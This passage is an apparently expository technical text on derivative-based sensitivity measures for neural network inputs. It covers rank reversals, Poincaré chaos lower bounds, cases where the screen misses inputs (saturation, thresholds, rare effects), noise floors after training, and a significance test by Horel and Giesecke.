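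In this example, ν only breaks a tie, but a small change makes it rank the two inputs in the wrong order. If we raise the coefficient of the first term from 1 to 1.5, x_1 has about twice the total index of x_2 (0.45 against 0.22), yet ν_1 is 2.47 and ν_2 is still 3.26. The weighted bound for uniform inputs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the original example, it lowers the value for x_2 from 0.938 to about 0.38 and is exact for the other inputs, so x_2 still ranks above x_1.

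The Ishigami function, a standard benchmark, does worse:

f = sin(x_1) + 7·sin²(x_2) + 0.1·x_3⁴·sin(x_1),

with all three inputs uniform between −π and π. Yang (2024), in *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link*, reports total indices of 0.558, 0.442 and 0.244. The average squared derivatives are about 7.7, 24.5 and 11.0. The input with the largest share of the variance has the smallest ν, and different units can't explain this because the inputs all have the same distribution. Rank reversals are not confined to benchmark formulas either; one occurs in a network that Horel and Giesecke trained.

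### When the ranking survives

Sobol' and Kucherenko also work out what happens when f is a product of one-variable functions. The ratio of ν_j to the variance involving x_j then depends only on the shape of the factor for x_j. For a uniform input on the unit interval and the factor x^m, it is

(m + 1)²·(2m + 1) / (2m − 1).

| Exponent m | Ratio of ν to variance | Upper bound divided by true index |
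|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 44 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 134 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 464 | 47 |

A high power stays near zero for most of the range and then climbs steeply over a short stretch. If one input enters through x and another through x^20, ν exaggerates the second input's importance by a factor of almost 40 relative to the first.

In the g-function, the ratio is 48 for every input, whatever its a_i, so the ranking is right even though the bound is loose. The ratio is constant because the factors are all vertically scaled copies of the same V-shaped curve, and this scaling multiplies the variance and the mean squared slope by the same amount. Kucherenko and Iooss mention linear functions and products as cases where the two rankings can agree. For products, the factors also need similar shapes, and for linear functions, the inputs need equal variances unless we multiply each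 ν_j by the variance of its input.

It is hard to know in advance whether a trained network meets such conditions, because that requires knowing the shape of each input's effect. Someone who knew those shapes would have little need for ν to rank the inputs.

### What a large value does establish

If the derivative with respect to x_j is non-zero at even one sampled point, the output depends on x_j, because moving x_j slightly from that point while holding the other inputs fixed changes the output. A larger ν_j doesn't make this dependence more certain. It also doesn't mean that x_j changes on its own in real data, where inputs often change together and their effects on the output can cancel even when the derivatives are large.

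The size of ν_j measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in x_j. Suppose we add random noise with mean zero and standard deviation s to x_j. If the slope hardly varies over a distance of s, the mean squared change in the output is about s²·ν_j. The total index instead measures the effect of replacing x_j with a new draw. In the ripple example, the typical (root mean square) change in the output is as follows.

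| Change to one input | Effect through x_1 | Effect through x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 |
| Noise of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A new draw | 0.41 | 0.01 |

So x_2 matters more for tiny errors and x_1 matters far more for large differences. Both rankings are correct answers, but to different questions.

Small errors matter when inputs come from imprecise sensors or people round them before entering them. A lender might ask whether rounding incomes to the nearest hundred could noticeably change credit scores. It then makes sense to rank inputs by s_j²·ν_j, where s_j is the typical error in input j. *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (Sudret and Mai, 2014) describes local sensitivity analysis as a study of small perturbations around nominal values, and ν_j extends this by averaging over all the points where the perturbation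 might occur.

Because this is an average, a network with a low value can still be very sensitive at a few points. Deliberate perturbations also change the output more than random ones of the same size. To first order, an attacker who can move the whole input by a small distance ε can change the output by ε times the length of the gradient. The effect of a random move of the same length is typically smaller by a factor of √d, where d is the number of input values. For an image with 150,000 pixel values, that factor is almost 400.

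If the lender wants to know why applicants receive different scores, small errors are irrelevant. The lender needs each input's share of the variation in the output, which a large ν_j doesn't provide.

Even variance is only one measure of variation. Yang considers the ratio x_1/x_2, where both inputs follow chi-squared distributions and the output has a long upper tail. The total indices, which are based on variance, are almost equal for the two inputs (0.546 and 0.547). An index based on entropy, which reflects the whole distribution of the output, is much higher for x_1 (0.510 against 0.213). The average squared derivative is higher for x_2 (0.021 against 0.0084), and multiplying each value by the variance of its input widens the gap.

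### Proving that an input matters

To prove that an input has a large total index, we need a lower bound. The signed average of the derivative, which is a poor screen because positive and negative slopes cancel, turns out to supply one. If x_j is normal with variance σ_j² and the inputs are independent, then

S_j^tot ≥ σ_j²·(E[∂f/∂x_j])² / D.

Integration by parts shows that the average slope equals the covariance of f and x_j divided by σ_j². Only the part of f that involves x_j contributes to this covariance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that part has a variance of at least the squared covariance divided by σ_j².

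In the three-input example, f = 2·max(0, x_1) + 0.1·x_2, the average slope for x_1 is 1 and the output variance is 1.373. So x_1 accounts for at least 73% of the variance (the true share is 99.3%). The upper bound of 1.46 gave no information. For x_2, the lower and upper bounds on the share are both 0.0073.

The lower bound is zero when the slopes cancel exactly, as they do for x_1² and for the interaction x_1·x_2. In *Sensitivity Analysis and Generalized Chaos Expansions. Lower Bounds for Sobol indices*, Roustant, Gamboa and Iooss (2019) recover the interaction by adding a term for each other input k. This term is σ_j²·σ_k² times the squared average of the mixed second derivative, again divided by D. For x_1·x_2, the lower bound is then 1, which is exact.

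Differentiating a ReLU network twice is not a valid way to compute that term, because the network is piecewise linear and software will return zero for every second derivative. An equivalent formula uses only first derivatives. It averages the product of the slope for x_j and the deviation of x_k from its mean, then divides by σ_k².

### Poincaré chaos expansions

Roustant and colleagues obtain bounds like these from a more general method, now called a Poincaré chaos expansion. The equation behind the Poincaré constant, g″ − V′·g′ = −λ·g, has a solution with the smallest positive λ and infinitely many others with larger values λ_2, λ_3 and so on. Each solution oscillates more than the one before. For a uniform input on the unit interval, the kth solution is √2·cos(kπx), with λ_k = k²π². For a standard normal input, the solutions are the Hermite polynomials, with λ_k = k.

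Multiplying together one solution per input, or the constant 1 for inputs left out, gives a set of uncorrelated building blocks, each with mean square 1. We can write f as a sum of these blocks with coefficients c. Then

- D·S_j^tot is the sum of c² over all blocks that involve x_j;
- ν_j is the sum of λ_k·c² over the same blocks, where k is the order of the solution used for x_j.

The upper bound therefore multiplies each block by λ_k/λ_1, which is k² for a uniform input and k for a normal one. ν produced the wrong rankings above because it gives extra weight to the part of the function that oscillates most.

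Sudret and Mai derived the formula for normally distributed inputs. In their tests on functions with 15 and 20 inputs, the upper bounds were close to the total indices for unimportant inputs but further above them for influential inputs, which are the ones people usually want to rank.

Any selection of blocks gives a lower bound on the total index, because the blocks left out could only add to the sum. Like the blocks themselves, their slopes are uncorrelated, so we can calculate each coefficient from the slopes of f instead of its values. Lüthen, Roustant and colleagues (2021) prove in *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* that no other set of building blocks that includes the constant function has this property.

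For the g-function with eight inputs, the 2019 formula uses just one cosine per input and the products of pairs. The table compares the result with the older lower bounds in Kucherenko and Iooss's survey.

| Input | Older lower bound | Poincaré lower bound | True total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 0.166 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| x_2 | 0.042 | 0.237 | 0.242 |
| x_3 | 0.0055 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| x_4 | 0.0017 | 0.010 | 0.0105 |

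Upper and lower bounds together can sometimes prove a ranking. The lower bound for x_2, 0.237, is above the upper bound for x_3, 0.167, so x_2 must have the larger total index. Kucherenko and Iooss write that the older bounds rank all the inputs correctly. The order is correct, but the ranges for x_1 and x_2 overlap, so for an unfamiliar function these bounds would not show which of the two ranks first. The expansion shows that x_1 does, because it assigns at least 70% of the variance to x_1 alone, which leaves at most 30% for everything that involves x_2.

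### What the lower bounds need

The inputs must be independent, and we need to know their distributions. Some distributions, such as the Laplace distribution, have no suitable set of solutions. Lüthen and colleagues deal with such cases by cutting off the extreme tails.

The choice of blocks also matters. The table relies on the second cosine because the g-function's effects are symmetric, which makes the first cosine give zero for every input. Including every block up to a given total order becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With 23 inputs there are 2,600 blocks up to order 3, but with 150,000 pixels there are more than 11 billion up to order 2. Lüthen and colleagues use sparse regression, which keeps only the blocks that contribute most to the fit.

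Too few sample points can also invalidate a lower bound. Random error in a coefficient makes its square too large on average, so the estimated bound can exceed the true index. On a flood model with eight inputs, Roustant and colleagues found that the estimates had large uncertainties with 100 points and stabilized with about 10,000 points.

How much derivatives help depends on how long they take to compute. Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues (2025) tested this on a similar flood model in *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions*. The derivative-based versions did better than the version without derivatives if computing a gradient took as long as one run of the model, and about as well if it took as long as eight runs, as it would with finite differences.

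For a network of moderate size, it is often simplest to skip the bounds and estimate the total indices directly by redrawing one input at a time. With 23 independent inputs and 10,000 points, this takes 240,000 evaluations, which require little compute for a small network.

### What to report

The safe result of a derivative screen is a bound on the combined effect of a set of inputs, such as "if the inputs are independent and have these distributions, these nine together account for at most 2% of the output variance." The remaining inputs are those that the screen could not remove. They are better listed in the order of the dataset than by ν_j, since readers will take a sorted list for a ranking. Anyone who needs a ranking should estimate the total indices, or claim only the comparisons that the upper and lower bounds prove.

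## When does the screen miss an input that the network uses?

A screen that keeps an unimportant input wastes a little of the user's effort, but one that drops an input the network relies on may lead someone to certify that the network ignores a feature when it does not. The bound on the total index rules out this second error only when its assumptions hold, and ordinary data and classifiers often break them. A score near zero means that the output is flat at the points where we took derivatives, but the output can still differ a lot from one of those points to another.

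### Gaps in the data

Suppose that x is uniform over two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. Roustant and colleagues give this as an example of a distribution with no Poincaré constant. A function can equal 0 on the lower interval and 1 on the upper one, and rise only in the gap. Its derivative is zero at every possible data point, but its variance is 0.25, so no multiple of the zero derivative is as large as the variance. A network can compute such a function with only two ReLUs, as max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 2).

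A logistic curve gives a less extreme version:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20·(x − 1.5))).

The output is 0.00005 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 2. The slope is 20·f·(1 − f), which is about 0.0009 at the edges of the gap and shrinks quickly further out. Averaging its square over the two stretches gives ν ≈ 10·e^(−20), or about 2×10⁻⁸, while the variance of the output is about 0.25. Someone who overlooked the gap and used 0.91, the constant for a uniform input between 0 and 3, would get an upper bound on the total index of less than one ten-millionth, when the true index is 1.

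A few cases inside the gap may not be enough to keep the screen from missing the input. If one case in a thousand falls there, spread evenly, ν rises by a factor of 160,000, to about 0.0033. With the constant of 0.91, the bound is still only 1.2%, so a 5% cutoff would drop the input. The correct constant for this distribution is at least about 250, because a function that climbs in a straight line across the gap has a variance of about 0.25 and a mean squared slope of only 0.001. With that constant, the bound is above 3, which is correct but too large to be useful. A histogram of each input can help in choosing its constant.

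The remedy is to change x by a realistic amount instead of a tiny one, by replacing its value in each row with the value from another row chosen at random. Half of these swaps cross the gap and change the output by almost 1, so the mean squared change is about 0.5. Half of that is about 0.25, which is the whole variance of the output.

### Saturated classifiers

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate saturation with f = 1 − exp(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which equals 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, but has a slope of exactly zero at x = 2.

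Averaging over many points solves this problem if the data cover the region where the output rises. With x uniform between 0 and 1, ν for the exponential example is 2.5. Averaging fails when every data point lies where the output is flat, and training pushes classifiers towards that state. The usual loss keeps falling as the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, and a network can get very close to both if the classes are well separated. The output then changes in the gap between the classes, where there are no data. This gap can exist even if no single input has a gap in its values.

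In such a network, the factor p(1 − p) makes the probability gradients tiny for every input. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) gives the general form for several classes, which also contains a factor of −p_c·p_i for the effect of another class i's logit on class c's probability. These products are also near 0 when one class has a probability near 1.

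For example, suppose a two-class network has the logit z = 6·x_1 + 4·x_2 and ignores x_3. The classes form tight clusters around x_1 = x_2 = 1 and x_1 = x_2 = −1, so z is about 10 or −10.

| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν from the logit | 36 | 16 | 0 |
| ν from the probability | 7×10⁻⁸ | 3×10⁻⁸ | 0 |

When applied to the probabilities, the screen suggests that the network uses none of its inputs. Adding up the bounds reveals the error. For independent inputs, the total indices add up to at least 1 because every part of the output variance involves at least one input, so valid upper bounds must also add up to at least 1. In this example, bounds computed with constants of 1 add up to less than a millionth, so some assumption must have failed. This check takes no extra computation, but it won't catch a single missed input if the bounds for the others are loose.

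### What logits fix

Taking derivatives of the logit removes the flattening in the last step, as the table shows, but the gradient of a single logit can still miss an input that affects the probabilities. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to every logit can give the logits arbitrary gradients without changing the probabilities. This can hide an input's effect or exaggerate it. Suppose class A has the logit 0 and class B has the logit −5·x_1. The gradient of A's logit is zero everywhere, yet the probability of A depends on x_1. The difference between the two logits is 5·x_1, which gives a score of 25. With more than two classes, the safest choice is the largest score over all pairs of logits.

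Because of this ambiguity, Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities. They make an exception for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, as the average squared derivative does. They also suggest using the logarithm of the probability. With two classes, its derivative is (1 − p) times the slope of the logit, so it vanishes when the network confidently puts an example in the class, but not when it confidently chooses the other class. In the example above, x_1 would score about 18, half its score from the logit.

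Using logits also doesn't help when the flattening happens deeper in the network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for this in a 22-layer image classifier. They took thirty random photographs, scaled the brightness of each from black up to its normal level, and recorded the score of the top class. The probability levelled off for all thirty, including some images whose final probability was well below 1. In most cases it levelled off by a fifth of normal brightness. The logits and the activity of the intermediate layers levelled off too.

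This experiment is good evidence that gradients at real images can understate what a network responds to. It is weaker evidence that a screen would miss a pixel, because it changed all the pixels together. A network can be insensitive to overall brightness but still sensitive to individual pixels.

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) provides a more controlled case. It uses networks with known inner workings that process a string one symbol at a time. Several versions classified strings identically but differed in how saturated their internal units were. For one test string, a gradient-based method gave every symbol a score of zero when applied to the most saturated version.

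Taking derivatives at points between the data can address hidden saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues average the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. In Sarpong and Commey's example, this method recovers the full change of 0.993 with a baseline of 0. The result depends on the baseline, and the points along the line may not resemble any of the data.

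### Binary, categorical and whole-number inputs

Training on a binary input b constrains the network's output at 0 and 1 but not its slope there, because the data has no values in between. The network could compute 3b² − 2b³, which rises from 0 to 1 as b does but has a slope of zero at both ends. If b is a fair coin flip, ν is 0 even though b explains all the variance in the output.

For an independent binary input, derivatives are unnecessary anyway. If b equals 1 with probability q, its total index is exactly

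q·(1 − q)·E[(f with b = 1 minus f with b = 0)²] / D.

This takes two evaluations of the network per row and needs no Poincaré constant.

For inputs with several categories, such as marital status, we can switch rows from one category to another. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, suggest switching every row to a single reference category. Each comparison then includes a real row, which limits how far the method strays from the data. But the altered row may be impossible, and predictions for such rows can be erratic. As with derivatives, we should square the changes in prediction before averaging them.

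Inputs that take whole-number values fall in between. Suppose a pixel has 256 brightness levels, scaled to run from 0 to 1. For the output to change by 0.1 between neighbouring levels, the slope between them would have to average 25.5, and for the screen to miss the pixel, the slope would have to return to zero at each level. That seems unlikely in a trained network. It is much more plausible for the number of missed payments, which may take only four or five values. Changing such an input by one whole unit and comparing the outputs shows whether the network uses it.

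*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) gives some evidence on how often slopes vanish at the observed values in practice. The study used networks trained on simulated data with known effects. For binary inputs, the gradients had a strong negative correlation with the true effects, probably because the networks interpolated oddly around 0 and 1. Yet when only half of the inputs mattered, ranking by gradient size separated the useful categorical inputs from the useless ones almost perfectly. The gradients were therefore a good guide to which discrete inputs the networks used, even though they were a poor guide to those inputs' effects. Real data may be harder, because the simulated data had no interactions or correlated inputs.

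### Hard thresholds

Let f(x) be 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise, where x is standard normal. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, and a random point almost never lands exactly there. So the computed ν is 0, although x alone determines the output.

The step itself has a ν of zero, but smooth approximations to it can have a large ν. For the logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−kx)), ν is about 0.066·k when k is large, which is 6.6 for k = 100 and 66 for k = 1,000. It grows without limit as the curve gets closer to a step.

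Some networks contain steps because they round their internal values. More often, the step comes after the network. A lender's software might approve everyone whose predicted probability of default is below 5%. The derivative of the approval is then zero for every input, even those with a nonzero derivative for the probability. The screen should therefore use the last quantity before the threshold.

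This isn't possible if the steps are inside the model. Scholbeck and colleagues discuss decision trees, whose predictions are entirely flat pieces, and recommend changing the input by enough to cross from one piece to the next. In the example above, a change of 1 takes x across the threshold in 34% of rows, and a change of 0.01 does so in 0.4%. A change of 0.00001, which would be reasonable for approximating a derivative, does so in about one row in 250,000, so a sample of 1,000 rows would almost certainly show no effect.

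*Differential Quantile-Based Sensitivity in Discontinuous Models* (2023) differentiates a summary of the output's distribution instead of the output itself. This can work because, if every x shifts upward by a small amount s, the share of cases above the threshold changes smoothly with s, at a rate of about 0.4 per unit. The paper derives such rates for quantile-based risk measures and applies them to credit risk and to discrete inputs. It leaves tree-based prediction models to future work. A further problem for screening is that upward and downward steps can cancel. For example, if f is 1 when x is between −1 and 1 and 0 otherwise, the rate of change of the average output is zero.

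### Inputs that matter only in rare cases

So far, the misses have come from broken assumptions. An input that the network uses only rarely gets a low score even when every assumption holds. Take

f = x_1 + 3·b·x_2,

where b is 1 in one case out of a thousand and 0 otherwise, x_1 and x_2 are standard normal, and all three are independent. The slope with respect to x_2 is 3 in the rare cases and 0 in the rest, so ν_2 = 0.001·9 = 0.009. In general, if an input matters only in a fraction p of cases, its score is p times the mean squared slope in those cases.

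The total index of x_2 is also 0.9%, so the screen's result is correct in that x_2 contributes little to the overall variance. But when b is 1, x_2 accounts for 90% of the variance. A lender with a million applicants would have about a thousand whose results depended mainly on x_2. If the law forbade lenders to consider x_2, a total index of 0.9% would be no defence, because the lender needs to know whether the network ever uses x_2, and an average over all applicants doesn't show that.

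With 1,000 rows, there is a 37% chance that b is never 1, in which case the estimate of ν_2 is exactly zero. With 10,000 rows, the chance falls to about 0.005%.

One remedy is to give more weight to the largest derivatives. Pizarroso and colleagues plot the generalised mean of the absolute derivatives against its exponent α, with the maximum as the last point. The values for the function above are as follows.

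| Exponent α | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 2 (√ν) | 1 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Maximum | 1 | 3 |

They advise looking further before deleting an input whose curve starts near zero and then climbs. If only α = 1 or 2 is checked, such an input can seem irrelevant even if it has the largest effect of any input in some region.

Maxima lead to more false alarms, however, and the main example in the same paper is arguably one of them. Its output is x_1² + 2·x_2 plus a tenth of the cube root of x_3, with standard normal inputs. The cube root is infinitely steep at zero, so the largest slope for x_3 in a big sample is very large, and Pizarroso and colleagues conclude that changes in x_3 near zero cause large changes in the output. But the curve is steep only very close to zero. Moving x_3 from −1 to 1 changes the output by only 0.2, and x_3 accounts for about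 0.1% of the variance. A high maximum is a reason to try realistic changes in that region, but it doesn't prove that the effect is large.

A high quantile is less sensitive to a single extreme point than the maximum, but it can still miss an input that the network rarely uses. In the example with b, the 99th percentile of the absolute slope for x_2 is 0, because fewer than 1% of cases use x_2. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks*, test each row separately for a zero derivative and then take a quantile of the results. In their toy example, they call an input insignificant if it tests as insignificant in more than half of the rows. This rule could dismiss an input that the network uses for 40% of people. The quantile should depend on the smallest share of cases that the user is unwilling to overlook.

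If we know in which cases an input might matter, we can average over those cases alone. Liu and colleagues similarly split the average for a ReLU between its active and inactive halves, but they don't divide by the size of each group. That division is essential when the network rarely uses the input, because it removes the factor p. Among the cases with b = 1, the score for x_2 is 9 instead of 0.009.

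If we don't know the group, Scholbeck and colleagues suggest fitting a decision tree to the individual effects to split the data into regions within which the effects are similar. The tree can find only groups that are in the sample, so it's best to use as many rows as possible.

### When common cases hide the main effect

A rare effect can account for most of the variance and still get a low score. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) constructed such a case to test the conjecture that, in a trained layer with weight matrix W, WᵀW is proportional to some power of the average gradient outer product (AGOP).

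Their data have four inputs. With probability 1 − p, the input is always the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0). With probability p, each input is 0, 1 or 2 at random. The label is

y = τ·x_1·x_2 + x_3·x_4,

and in their experiment τ was 0.02 and p was 0.00001. At the common point, the slopes for x_1 and x_2 are 0.02, and those for x_3 and x_4 are 0. The larger term, x_3·x_4, has non-zero slopes only at the rare points.

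For a network that has learned the label exactly, ν is about 0.0004 for x_1 and x_2 and about 0.000017 for x_3 and x_4, a ratio of 24 to 1. Yet over 99.9% of the output's variance comes from x_3·x_4, because the output hardly varies except at the rare points. Zurada's proposed rule, which sorts the scores and cuts at the largest gap, would delete x_3 and x_4. The bound does not rule out this error, because the inputs are discrete and depend on one another.

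The network's weights do not match the AGOP. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a small network with weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the smallest weights that can compute the function. Because the coefficient of x_3·x_4 is 50 times that of x_1·x_2, most of the weight goes to x_3 and x_4. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP, which would be 1 if they were proportional, was below 0.068. A formula that the paper derives from the conditions for a minimum of the training loss had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with WᵀW.

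The dataset is deliberately extreme, and few real datasets will have a single point that makes up 99.999% of cases. A milder version could occur in fraud detection, where almost all payments may be routine. Averaging separately over the unusual cases corrects the ranking. In this example, leaving out the common point gives scores of about 0.0007 for x_1 and x_2 and 1.7 for x_3 and x_4.

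## How small is the value for an ignored input after training?

In most of the examples so far, an ignored input had a score of exactly 0 because we wrote down functions that left it out. Training almost never produces such a function. A network starts with random weights on every input, and training changes them only to the extent that this reduces the error on a finite set of examples. An irrelevant input, one that doesn't help to predict the label, therefore usually ends up with a small positive ν_j. This value is the noise floor, and a small score is hard to interpret without knowing it.

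### Fitting the noise

The simplest network has no hidden layer and just computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose that its d inputs are independent and standard normal, that the label is a weighted sum of some of them plus noise with variance σ², and that least squares sets the weights from n examples. The weight of an irrelevant input is zero on average over many datasets, but in any one dataset the input has a chance correlation with the noise, and least squares fits it. The derivative is the weight itself, so the expected score is

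E[ν_j] = σ² / (n − d − 1).

With 200 examples, 100 inputs and σ = 1, an ignored input has a score of about 0.01 after training. In the three-input example, x_2 also had a score of 0.01, even though the function contained x_2. With 100,000 examples, the score of an ignored input drops to 0.00001, so a score of 0.01 would be strong evidence that the input is relevant.

The floor exists because the fitted network depends on the irrelevant input, with a slope of about 0.1 in the small dataset. It is not an error in measuring ν_j, so averaging over more points doesn't lower it. Larger networks can have a high floor even with few inputs, because they have many more weights that can fit the noise. Correlation between the irrelevant input and the others raises the floor further.

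### Weights that training never changes

The clearest case is an input that is zero in every training example. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has many of these because the pixels in the corners are always black.

Unit i in the first layer computes

a_i = Σ_j W_ij·x_j + b_i.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to W_ij is δ_i·x_j, where δ_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to a_i. If x_j is always 0, this gradient is 0 at every step, so W_ij keeps its random starting value. But the derivative of the output with respect to x_j is

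∂f/∂x_j = Σ_i W_ij·∂f/∂a_i,

which has no factor of x_j and is generally not zero. The score ν_j then reflects the random starting weights, passed through later layers that learned from other inputs.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi calculate the size of this leftover gradient in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023). Their network has d inputs, m ReLU units, first-layer weights that start with variance 1/d, and fixed output weights of ±1/√m. At a point where k units are active, the derivative for a dead input is a sum of k uncorrelated terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1/(md), so its expected square is k/(md). If half the units are active, that is 1/(2d), or about 0.0006 for an image with 784 pixels. With ℓ dead inputs, the squared derivatives should add up to about kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that the sum is at least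 half this value, and that it is at most twice this value, each with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

Their theorem also covers inputs that vary, as long as the data lie in a subspace with fewer than d dimensions. Any n examples span at most n dimensions, so with 1,000 inputs and 200 examples, training leaves the weights unchanged in at least 800 directions. The starting weights remain in those directions and can contribute to every input's score.

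A positive score for a dead pixel is correct in the sense that brightening the pixel would change the output. This dependence makes no difference on data like the training data. The pixel never varies there, so its Poincaré constant is 0, and so is the bound on its total index. The leftover weights matter if the data change later. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) trained MNIST networks without a weight penalty and tested them on corrupted images. They drew the starting weights from ranges between ±0.001 and ±1, and the smaller ranges gave better accuracy on most kinds of corruption.

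Weight decay gradually shrinks the ν_j left over from the starting weights. For a dead input, only the penalty changes the weights, and each step of gradient descent multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. In the network of Melamed and colleagues, T steps multiply ν_j by (1 − ηλ)^(2T). With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, about 37% of ν_j remains after 10,000 steps and about 0.005% after 100,000. Smaller starting weights also reduce the leftover ν_j, which is proportional to their variance.

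It is easier to delete constant columns before training. A column that always equals the same nonzero number acts as an extra bias term, and subtracting each column's mean, as is common, turns it into a column of zeros.

### A significance test based on ν_j

Horel and Giesecke asked how large ν_j could be by chance if an input were irrelevant. They assume that the label is Y = f_0(X) + ε, where f_0 is the unknown regression function and ε is noise. The null hypothesis is that

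E[(∂f_0/∂x_j)²] = 0,

and the test statistic is ν_j for the fitted network f_n, averaged over the data. The main assumptions are these:

- The network has one hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve. The sizes of the weights have fixed limits, and the number of units K grows slowly enough that K^(2+1/d)·log K grows no faster than n.
- The inputs fill a d-dimensional box, and their density is bounded and positive everywhere in it. This rules out categorical inputs, constants and exact copies.
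- The function f_0 is smooth, and a constant B limits the combined size of the function and its derivatives up to order d/2 + 2 (rounded down).
- Training finds very nearly the best fit, in squared error, that the network can achieve.

Under these assumptions and a further technical condition, the error f_n − f_0 shrinks at a known rate. When we multiply it by

r_n = (n / log n)^((d+1)/(4d+2)),

it converges to a random function h*. Under the null hypothesis f_0 has no slope in x_j, so any slope in f_n comes from the error. It follows that r_n²·ν_j converges to the mean squared derivative of h*.

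According to this result, the floor falls slowly as the number of examples grows. With eight inputs, increasing the number from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the floor by a factor of about ten. In the linear example, the same increase would lower it by a factor of 100.

To find the distribution of the limit, Horel and Giesecke write h* as a sum of simple functions, such as sines and cosines for independent uniform inputs. The limit then has the distribution of

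B² · [Σ_i (α_ij² / c_i⁴)·χ_i²] / [Σ_i χ_i² / c_i²],

where each χ_i² is the square of an independent standard normal number, α_ij is the factor that appears when we differentiate function i with respect to x_j, and c_i is a weight that grows with the function's frequency. They describe this as a mixture of chi-square distributions. A computer can draw many samples from it, and the test rejects the null hypothesis if r_n²·ν_j is above their 95th percentile.

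The variance of the label noise doesn't appear in the formula, so the scale of the distribution depends entirely on B, which is unknown in practice. Horel and Giesecke take the shape of the distribution from the theory and estimate its scale by adding several random inputs before training and comparing the largest score among those inputs with samples drawn for B = 1.

### How the test did

The simulation used eight independent inputs, uniform between −1 and 1, and the label

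Y = e^(x_5·x_6) + x_2·x_3 + x_1² + cos(x_4) + x_7/10 + 8 + ε,

where ε had a standard deviation of 0.01. The label doesn't depend on x_8. Horel and Giesecke trained a network with 25 hidden units on 100,000 examples. The table compares its scores with the exact values for f_0 and with a leave-one-out measure, the rise in error after retraining without the input.

| Input | ν_j of the network | Exact value for f_0 | Leave-one-out |
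|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 0.089 |
| x_2, x_3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.112 |
| x_4 | 0.267 | 0.273 | 0.021 |
| x_5, x_6 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.130 |
| x_7 | 0.0101 | 0.01 | 0.0035 |
| x_8 | 0.0000042 | 0 | 0.0000035 |

The score of x_8 is 2,400 times smaller than that of x_7, the weakest relevant input. But even in this easy case, with plenty of data and hardly any noise, its score is about 1,400 times higher than a linear regression with the same noise and sample size would give. The network's error on new data was 0.00031, while the noise variance is only 0.0001, so most of this score probably comes from imperfect fitting rather than label noise.

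x_1 ranks first by ν_j but fifth by leave-one-out. With independent inputs and a good fit, the leave-one-out measure approximates the part of the output variance that involves the input, which for x_1 is 4/45, or about 0.089. The curve x_1² is steep near the ends of the range of x_1, which raises ν_1 much more than it raises the variance.

Horel and Giesecke then repeated the test on 250 new datasets. It detected all seven relevant inputs every time, but it also flagged x_8 as significant in 35% of the datasets, when the rate should have been 5%. They suggest that their approximation, which cuts off the sums in the formula above, may understate how much the statistic varies in a finite sample.

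A second approximation replaces the sums with 500 random networks. It draws a random number for each network, with a variance equal to the network's mean squared output, and selects the network with the highest number. The mean squared derivative of that network is one sample from the limit. With this method, the test never found x_8 significant. This result, which Horel and Giesecke regard as perfect, shows that the threshold was too high. A test with a true false-positive rate of 5% would produce about 12 false positives in 250 datasets, and the probability of it producing none is about three in a million. The high threshold did no harm here because the gap between x_7 and x_8 was huge, but it could make the test miss a weaker relevant input.

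Another experiment used inputs with correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 within three pairs. The false-positive rate was 0.4%. But x_8 was still independent of all the other inputs, so the experiment did not test the hard case of an irrelevant input that closely follows a relevant one.

On real data from 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, the test found 64 of 68 inputs significant. The other four, all measures of median price changes, had scores between 0.000014 and 0.000044. The price at the previous sale had the highest score, 1.64.

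The theorem does not cover deep networks, because the known bounds on their complexity are too weak for the proof. *Conditional nonparametric variable screening by neural factor regression* (2024) provides a derivative-based test for deep ReLU networks. The test smooths the network after training because the derivatives of ReLU networks are irregular. Its statistic therefore uses the derivatives of the smoothed function, which can differ from those of the original network.

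### Retraining on shuffled data

We can also measure the floor directly. *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* uses the same statistic but replaces the theory with repeated training:
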